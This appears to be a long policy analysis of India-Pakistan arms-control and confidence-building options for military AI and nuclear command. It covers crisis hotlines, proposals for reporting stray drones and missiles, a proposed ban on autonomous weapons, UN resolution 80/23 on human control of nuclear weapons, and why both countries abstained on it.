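| 2007, nuclear accidents | To report at once any nuclear-weapon accident that could spread radiation or risk nuclear war | No publicly known use | Accidents with conventional weapons |

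The hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations, which they used to agree the May 2025 ceasefire, also survived. More routine cooperation has continued. Xinhua's *Pakistan, India exchange updated lists of prisoners under consular access agreement* (2026) reported that on 1 July 2026 Pakistan gave India the names of 250 prisoners and India gave Pakistan the names of 439.

None of the agreements in the table lets either country inspect the other. Under the 1988 agreement, each government decides which facilities to list, and neither publishes its list, so outsiders do not know whether Kirana Hills is on Pakistan's. The agreement prohibits actions "aimed at" destroying or damaging a nuclear facility. If India's munition landed at Kirana Hills by accident, India did not break the agreement, even if the site was listed.

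India's accidental BrahMos launch in 2022 exposed a more serious gap in the two countries' agreements. The missile-test agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and the nuclear-accident agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, so neither clearly required India to notify Pakistan about a cruise missile launched by mistake without a nuclear warhead. The 1991 airspace agreement is the closest fit, but it calls for the results of an investigation, which would take far longer than the missile's seven-minute flight. The two countries could close this gap with a short rule requiring each to immediately report any missile or armed drone it loses control of near the border.

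### Understandings between the two governments

Khan thinks India and Pakistan could informally agree not to use cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command. Sethi would prohibit cyberattacks on nuclear command itself and on the communication lines leaders would need in a crisis.

Experts in the United States and China made similar proposals in September 2026, in *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Reuters described the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding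 on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

Sisson's rule addresses software that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions, but it would still let a person order an attack. Pakistan mainly fears a deliberate Indian attack, so Sisson's rule would do less for it than Sethi's. All of these promises would be hard to enforce, because a spy who breaks into a command network to read messages may look exactly like one preparing to shut it down, and neither country is likely to give up spying.

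In her commentary for CISS, Saima Aman Sial argues that India and Pakistan have no crisis procedures designed for AI. She wants robust communication channels, talks about new technologies in command and control, and agreements on responsible military use of AI. She does not say what the procedures would contain. Her example of the 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president shows why one useful procedure would be an agreed way to confirm that a call really came from a minister or commander. A code word exchanged in advance would defeat many faked voices, however convincing.

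Topychkanov would start with talks on nuclear doctrine that pay special attention to military AI. Sial and the Russian researcher Dmitry Stefanovich also recommended a regional dialogue of this kind. Each country could first publish more about its military AI research without waiting for the others. The 1999 Lahore memorandum had already committed India and Pakistan to discuss their doctrines, so the proposal partly renews an earlier commitment.

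Such talks would meet resistance, especially in Pakistan, which deliberately keeps its threshold for nuclear use vague. A narrower subject might be easier. Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for very different levels of automation. India and Pakistan could also start by discussing whether human control requires a person only to give the launch order or also to check the warning that prompted it. Neither country would have to reveal when it would use nuclear weapons.

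### A three-way process or a treaty

Meegoda models risk-reduction centres on the pair run by the United States and Russia, which are permanent offices that exchange routine notices about missiles and other military matters. The American centre added cybersecurity in 2013. The centres' main advantage over an emergency hotline is regular use. Staff who exchange messages every week are more likely to notice a broken line, and to recognise an unusual message, than officers who call each other only in a crisis.

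His second model is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea. He expects underwater drones to make such an agreement more necessary in South Asia, and Topychkanov adds that it should cover autonomous weapons. Meegoda counts an incidents-at-sea agreement among the newer ideas for the region, although India and Pakistan had already promised in the Lahore memorandum to negotiate one.

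India and Pakistan's 1991 agreement includes a three-nautical-mile rule for warships, which was tested by a collision in September 2026. India said a Pakistani naval vessel had approached one of its warships at high speed in the north Arabian Sea. According to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026), the Indian foreign ministry accused Pakistan of breaking Article 10 of the agreement. The rule did not prevent the collision, but India could cite it in its protest. A navy using an uncrewed vessel would also have to decide how the vessel should answer another ship's signals and who would be responsible if it did not.

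The treaty Kumaraguru proposes would ban the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block progress. She suggests moving the negotiations elsewhere if necessary. As a precedent, she cites a 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war.

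The most valuable part of Kumaraguru's proposal is its strict definition of human control. The operator must understand the situation, have the necessary information and enough time, and be able to intervene immediately before the weapon uses force. Approving a machine's suggestion is not enough. She is writing about conventional weapons, but a prime minister with ten seconds to approve a prepared nuclear response would also fail her test.

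If diplomats applied the same standard to air defence, however, they might outlaw systems that must react within seconds to protect a city or a ship. The ban would also not cover software that searches satellite images for missile launchers, because the software does not attack anyone. Most Pakistani fears about Indian AI concern this kind of surveillance, so the treaty would do little to relieve them.

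Topychkanov doubts that either country wants the ban, and he sees no agreed way to verify it. States could begin without verification, as they did with the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, or they could report where they have deployed autonomous weapons and keep them within agreed areas. He points out that nuclear arms control has never banned a technology still in research and development. Governments usually learn what to limit only after testing or using a weapon.

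Khan describes the two governments as far apart on banning lethal autonomous weapons. Pakistan has been one of the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits, while India prefers flexible, non-binding rules. Pakistan has a clear interest in a ban, since it would also restrain a richer rival. Its support may still be sincere, but that interest gives India another reason to be suspicious.

### Binding rules or voluntary ones?

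Meegoda argues that confidence-building measures have to be legally binding to last. He cites a 1999 book edited by the American analyst Michael Krepon for the claim that political promises gave India and Pakistan "the latitude to skirt proper implementation". Khan and Sethi rely more on declarations, informal understandings and steps each country takes on its own.

The history of the Lahore memorandum partly supports Meegoda's argument. Its promises on missile tests and nuclear accidents became separate agreements in 2005 and 2007, but those to discuss doctrines and prevent incidents at sea never led to comparable agreements. The subjects covered by the binding agreements were also narrower and less controversial, so legal form may not explain their success.

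India suspended the Indus treaty even though it was legally binding. Meegoda could reply that suspending a treaty at least has diplomatic consequences, whereas a government can drop an informal promise without telling anyone. He concedes that even good measures "could come unstuck at a moment's notice" without progress on the region's border disputes.

Binding rules make the most sense for actions that the other country can see. Pakistan can tell whether an Indian warship came too close, and India can track a Pakistani missile test. Neither can see whether the other's air-defence crews wait for a second confirmation, and a treaty would not change that. A government's own interest in avoiding accidents is a better guarantee that it will follow rules inside its command system than a legal promise that the other country cannot check.

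### With or without China

Meegoda wants China included because India, Pakistan and China are all nuclear rivals or partners of one another. Many Indian analysts would agree, since India also plans against China.

But China has long been unwilling to discuss nuclear weapons formally with India, which it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. India might also worry about facing China and its partner Pakistan in three-way talks. More optimistically, experts from the three countries have already met unofficially, although Topychkanov found that they tended to avoid discussing nuclear weapons and emerging technologies.

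Which countries should take part depends on the measure. A limit on India's surveillance satellites would need China's participation. India and Pakistan could handle a call about a stray drone in Punjab without China, and waiting for China to join would only delay setting up a channel for such calls. Centres for India and Pakistan could also start with those two members and admit China later.

### What could work now

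India and Pakistan were not holding an official dialogue in 2026. Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, wrote in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026) that relations were perhaps colder than at almost any time since 1947. In June, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that all channels to Pakistan were closed (Siddharth Singh, *All Channels to Pak are Currently Closed, No Updates Expected*, 2026). Two days after that article appeared, the two countries exchanged their lists of prisoners.

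Unofficial meetings have continued. In June 2026 former diplomats, retired officers and politicians from both countries met in Colombo. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) cites sources who said that serving foreign ministry officials from both countries also attended, which would make the meeting partly official, or "Track 1.5". The participants discussed terrorism, water, and how to communicate and prevent escalation in a crisis. Daily FT's *India, Pakistan hold backchannel talks in Colombo* (2026) cites an Indian broadcaster's report of similar talks in Bangkok.

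Misri denied any official Indian participation and called the meetings private events that "don't hold much value", according to The Pioneer's *India has no role in India-Pak track 2 talks* (2026). The two accounts conflict on whether Indian officials took part. It is hard to tell which is right, because Yousaf relied on unnamed sources and Misri had a political reason to deny contact. In September, a Pakistani think tank's security dialogue that had invited two Indians did not go ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Two Indian activists were invited to scrapped security dialogue in Pakistan* (2026).

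None of these reports mentions AI as a topic. Indian and Pakistani experts discussed it in Colombo in 2019, but no recent Track II dialogue between the two countries is publicly known to have done so. Crisis communication would be a natural place to introduce it, since participants could discuss drones and forged audio without discussing nuclear doctrine.

American and Chinese experts have a clearer route to their governments. Sisson and Jiang took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and Baptista and Chen report that its work helps inform official talks. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was also among the planned subjects of President Xi Jinping's White House visit in September 2026. But neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals.

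Hotlines can also go unanswered, as they did in February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials will not speak until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. India likewise did not promptly call Pakistan about the BrahMos. A drone channel would therefore need standing orders that let a duty officer report the basic facts at once, without a minister's approval.

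India and Pakistan could adopt the pause rule, air gaps and simulations immediately, because these need no agreement. Each could also make a public statement about human control, though this would achieve less. The three-way process and the weapons ban have almost no chance while relations are this poor. Formal talks on doctrine would also have to wait.

A modest version of Khan's drone channel is the most promising step that requires both countries to cooperate. Their directors of military operations could add drones and stray missiles to the subjects they already discuss on their hotline, so the step would not require a new institution. India could present the change as a technical matter between two armies, without having to say it had resumed dialogue with Pakistan.

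## Why international pledges on human control do not cover India and Pakistan

Indian and Pakistani diplomats have told the United Nations that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country has joined an international pledge to that effect. Other nuclear-armed states made the best-known pledges among themselves, so India and Pakistan could not take part. Both abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on one in 2025.

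### What the pledges cover

None of the statements below is legally binding, and they differ in how much of the nuclear command system they cover.

| Date | Who made it | What humans should control | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Not included |
| November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not included |
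| October and November 2025 | Pakistan and India, in separate statements | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Each spoke for itself |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, by 118 votes to 9 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Both abstained |

The 2022 promise appeared in a working paper for a conference reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the promise only for themselves. The conference did not adopt their paper and ended that August without agreeing on a final document. France repeated the promise for all three in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

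Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the 2024 statement when they met in Lima, Peru. Its narrower wording matters most for warning systems. Suppose software classified a radar track as an incoming missile and sent the result straight to a president, who then ordered retaliation. The Biden-Xi wording would arguably permit this, because a person made the decision. The 2022 wording would also require a person to be involved in assessing the radar track, since the assessment informs the decision. Neither text specifies how carefully that person would have to check the track.

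Broader agreements on military AI have not committed both countries to human control either. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. The first version contained the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the version that other states endorsed that November. Neither India nor Pakistan had endorsed the declaration by late 2024. The promise reappeared in September 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but India did not endorse the blueprint.

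### A resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

Mexico led the drafting of General Assembly resolution 80/23, which was adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. According to Patil and Rawat's ORF article, the resolution also calls on states to adopt and publish policies affirming that these systems will not be able to start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

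The resolution is only a recommendation, so a vote in favour would not have legally bound India or Pakistan. It also has no inspectors or penalties. Mexico told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that its text proposed no new mechanism or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. India, Pakistan and China abstained, according to the official United Nations roll call. The other six nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against it, along with Argentina and Burundi.

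The full Assembly voted 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents, the same eight plus the Central African Republic. It does not list the states that abstained, so the committee's roll call is the better evidence on India, Pakistan and China.

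The three Western states that had promised human control in 2022 voted against a resolution demanding it. They objected that it gave too little weight to AI's possible benefits. Russia argued that the resolution was premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and that nuclear-armed states should lead any such discussion. China found "commendable elements" in the draft but thought parts of it overemphasised the risks and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command.

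None of these governments argued that a machine should be able to launch nuclear weapons. Patil and Rawat think the major nuclear powers opposed the resolution to avoid future commitments that could limit their options. This is plausible, because the resolution would have imposed few legal obligations on them, but other states could have cited it against them later.

The complaint about vague concepts was more than an excuse, since Switzerland shared part of it despite voting for the resolution. Switzerland told the committee that the text did not address what was specific about human control of nuclear weapons or explain clearly enough how the follow-up work should proceed. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) also records the opposite complaint from Egypt. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had tried to win over nuclear-armed states by giving up much of the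 text's original ambition, and that those states had rejected it anyway.

### India's explanation

In its written explanation, India (2025) said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". It abstained because it considered AI in nuclear command a complex subject that needs more discussion, including about concepts that states understand differently. It added that AI could improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

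The last objection is the weakest, because Mexico's text concerned one use of AI and acknowledged that AI could help with monitoring and verification. The point about improving nuclear command is better evidence of what India wants. A government that intended to keep AI out of its warning and communications systems would have little reason to defend the technology's benefits there. India did not say that it had such a system or planned to build one, but its statement would allow AI to detect an attack, assess it and advise the prime minister, as long as a person gives the order.

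India repeated the sentence at a higher level on 24 February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Ballawar (2026), who used to work in the policy planning division of India's foreign ministry, quotes him in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*.

Ballawar thinks India abstained because it worried that the resolution neglected the security concerns of some states, particularly nuclear-armed ones outside the NPT, and could create unequal obligations. He does not think India opposed the resolution's aims. In his account, India wanted rules that came from an inclusive process based on consensus, and he calls the abstention "less a rejection than a demand for higher standards of multilateral legitimacy". He also argues that heavy automation would undermine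 India's doctrine, which depends on political leaders deliberately deciding to retaliate.

This is a reasonable guess about Indian thinking, but India did not mention the NPT or unequal obligations when it explained its vote. It did raise the NPT at the same session, when it explained its vote against a different resolution that urged it to join the treaty. Ballawar may be right that the same grievance influenced both votes. A simpler explanation is that India agrees with the principle and wants to keep its options open on everything else.

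The demand for consensus also lets any participant block an agreement, a drawback Ballawar does not discuss. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, complained to the First Committee that two states, which it did not name, had for decades blocked talks on a treaty to end production of nuclear bomb material. Pakistan told the same meeting that a treaty covering only future production, and not existing stocks, would be a "non-starter". If India insisted on consensus for a rule about AI in nuclear command, Pakistan or any other nuclear-armed member could block it.

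India's vote could still change. India (2024) abstained on that year's General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. India (2025) voted for a new one and thanked its sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, but still wanted the main discussion to stay in the UN convention on conventional weapons. India might likewise support a later text on nuclear command if it described the benefits of AI and defined its terms, though nuclear command is a much more sensitive subject.

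### Pakistan's explanation

Pakistan came closest to matching India's promise three days before India explained its vote, when the Pakistani delegate told the same committee that "decisions regarding employment of nuclear weapons should only be taken by humans". Pakistan's "should" expresses a rule for every nuclear-armed state, while India's "would" describes how India itself would act. This difference may mean little, because Pakistan's words come from an automatic transcript and neither delegate explained the choice of verb.

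Pakistan gave two reasons for abstaining. The first was that the resolution dealt only with nuclear command, when AI-enabled decision support and fully autonomous systems could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. This is close to Sahar Khan's argument about conventional forces, and lets Pakistan raise concerns about India's AI without naming India. The second reason was that nuclear-armed states differ in how much they publish about their command systems. Pakistan publishes very little, so following a call to adopt and publish a policy on AI would have been a bigger change for Pakistan than for the United States.

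Pakistan was more favourable to parts of the text than India was. It voted for a preamble paragraph on the risks of AI in nuclear command, including malfunction, exploitation and intrusion, while India and China abstained. Switzerland thought the paragraph exaggerated the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Pakistan's delegate said Pakistan had also voted for the fourth operative paragraph, but the official roll call records an abstention. Delegations can correct a mistaken vote afterwards, so the delegate may have been describing the vote Pakistan meant to cast.

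The two countries' objections conflict. Mexico could meet India's by adding more about the benefits of AI, but Pakistan would then probably find the text even less adequate. Mexico could meet Pakistan's main objection by extending the text to cover AI in conventional targeting and decision support. India would probably resist that because it wants those capabilities against China as well as Pakistan. Adding definitions might help with both countries if the definitions did not require either to reveal how its command system works.

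Pakistan has been keener on rules for autonomous weapons, and in 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on them. In an undated statement on military AI, it warned that AI was moving "from algorithms to armaments" without adequate guardrails, and asked whether humans would continue to hold the "off switch". Pakistan can want binding rules on autonomous weapons and still be wary of a non-binding resolution on nuclear weapons, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not require it to publish anything about its nuclear command.

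Both countries have found it easier to support broad texts. The roll call shows that India, Pakistan and China all voted for a separate 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, which the United States and Russia opposed. India abstained on two of the resolution's paragraphs because it does not accept that international human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict (India, 2025).

The Assembly used that resolution to set up informal talks in Geneva. At a session India co-sponsored there in June 2026, the Indian ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. These talks could eventually help states agree on definitions, but they deal with military AI in general, and a statement about accountability for force does not set a rule for nuclear warning software.

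### Did the format exclude them, or did they choose to stay out?

The format of the first two pledges is enough to explain why they did not include India or Pakistan. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear device before 1967, so India and Pakistan could join only as states without nuclear weapons. India told the First Committee that there was "no question" of doing so. Pakistan called the treaty "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and said it was not bound by the conclusions of the treaty's review conferences. Even if the 2022 conference had adopted the human-control promise as a decision, Pakistan would have rejected any claim that the promise applied to it. The 2024 statement was between two presidents, so nobody else could have signed it.

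The format of the pledges only partly explains why they do not cover India and Pakistan. No treaty prevented either government from making the same pledge as France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two could also have issued their own version of the Biden-Xi statement, as they have made bilateral nuclear agreements since 1988. Both belong to the General Assembly, and its resolution did not require them to join the NPT.

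The other nuclear-armed states' votes are the best evidence against attributing India's and Pakistan's abstentions to the NPT. China also abstained, although it belongs to the treaty, is one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, and had already affirmed human control with the United States. The other four, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia, voted against. Being outside the treaty may have added to India's and Pakistan's reluctance, but the five states with all the treaty's privileges were at least as reluctant.

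Australia pointed out that two paragraphs of the resolution's preamble supported the existing commitments of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and Pakistan had made no comparable international commitment that the sponsors could cite. A government that wants recognition as a responsible nuclear power may dislike a text that presents four others as the models. However, neither India nor Pakistan gave this as a reason for its position, and China did not vote in favour even though it was one of the four.

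India and Pakistan were excluded from the pledges of 2022 and 2024, but they chose to abstain in 2025. Including them in talks among the recognised nuclear powers would end the exclusion, but it would not address India's wish to use AI in nuclear command or Pakistan's reluctance to publish its policy.

### India's objection to regional arms control

An agreement between just the two countries would avoid the NPT. Pakistan has long promoted regional arms control. In November 2025, the First Committee passed four Pakistani resolutions on arms control and security, as reported in Arab News' *UN disarmament panel passes Pakistan-led resolutions on arms control, nuclear security* (2025). One of them concerned regional control of conventional arms.

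India rejects the idea behind that text. Explaining its vote on the previous year's version, India (2024) argued that states' security concerns extend beyond narrowly defined regions and that preserving a balance of defence capabilities within a region was "both unrealistic and unacceptable". It also saw no need for the Conference on Disarmament to draw up principles for regional arms control.

India objects to a balance with Pakistan because it would limit India's forces while those of its rival China could keep growing. Pakistan reasonably answers that most of India's wars have been with Pakistan, and that a country facing a much larger neighbour has good reason to want a balance. But India has little to gain from accepting this argument.

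India does not oppose every regional measure. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, records in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) that the Assembly adopted Pakistan's texts on regional disarmament and on regional confidence-building measures without a vote, though any state could have requested one. The text on conventional arms went to a vote and passed by 179 to 1, with 2 abstentions.

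A joint promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons would be much closer to a confidence-building measure than to a limit on forces. It would not reduce India's arsenal or stop India from matching China. India's stated reasons for opposing regional arms control therefore do not rule out such a promise.

Distrust is a larger obstacle. In 2025, Pakistan abstained on India's annual resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which recommends lowering the alert status of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's delegate said that the main sponsor was itself increasing the danger in South Asia by expanding its arsenal and raising the readiness of its forces. India could respond similarly to a Pakistani proposal on human control. Each government tends to judge the other's proposals by what it thinks of the other's conduct, even when it shares the stated aim.

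### What a joint pledge would add

A joint pledge would change very little on paper, since the Indian and Pakistani governments have each already stated the same principle. The ORF article reports an argument from non-nuclear states that the security dilemma is worse because it is difficult to check how far AI has entered nuclear systems. India and Pakistan would face this difficulty immediately.

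To check a pledge, inspectors would have to examine the software inside each country's nuclear command posts. A program that recommends a launch and one that can order it might differ only in a connection or a permission setting, which engineers could change after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also need to rule out a second system elsewhere. Neither country would let its rival's experts look that closely, because the inspection would also reveal how to attack the command system.

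India's statements on other subjects show that it has little trust in such promises. At the same UN session, it argued that a voluntary halt to producing nuclear bomb material was inferior to a treaty because it would be "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable". The same description would apply to a joint pledge on human control. Pakistan holds that verification must follow from obligations that states have negotiated in a treaty. Either government could make an unverified promise without contradicting its position, but these positions suggest that neither would rely on the other's promise.

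The pledge would still have some effect, particularly against an automated system meant to deter the other side. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. If Pakistan had promised India that people would always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, it could not announce a system like the Soviet Dead Hand without openly breaking its word. A written promise would also help Indian or Pakistani officials argue against such a system inside their government. It would do much less to prevent a secret system, which a government might build to ensure retaliation after its leaders had died.

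The pledge would not have covered the dangers that arose in past crises. If both countries had signed it in January 2022, India's accidental launch of the BrahMos that March would not have broken it. Neither would India's strike on Nur Khan air base in May 2025, even if the munition had come down on Kirana Hills. People controlled India's nuclear weapons throughout, and the danger was what Pakistani leaders might have concluded from events outside nuclear command.

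A pledge could cover more than the launch order, but each addition would make agreement harder.

| What the pledge would cover | What it would help prevent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The order to use nuclear weapons | An openly announced automatic launch system | Little, since both already accept the principle |
| Warning and advice to leaders | A leader acting on an unchecked software assessment | India sees benefits in AI for nuclear command, and a missile may leave no time to check |
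| AI that searches for missile launchers | Pakistan's fear of losing its deterrent | India wants the same software to watch China |

The commitment in the middle row is the most useful to negotiate. The two governments could promise, for example, that an officer would examine the original sensor readings before any AI assessment of an attack reached the prime minister. This would not stop India from improving its warning system with AI. But when a missile's flight lasts only eight minutes, the check could use up the time the software had saved, so the promise would be more realistic for reports that the other side was preparing to attack.

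Neither side could verify that the other had kept this promise either. But each would have reasons to keep it, because a false report of an attack could destroy the country that believed it. India and Pakistan could start with the sentence they have both used at the UN, then try to agree on whether a person who approves a software assessment without seeing the evidence has really made the decision.
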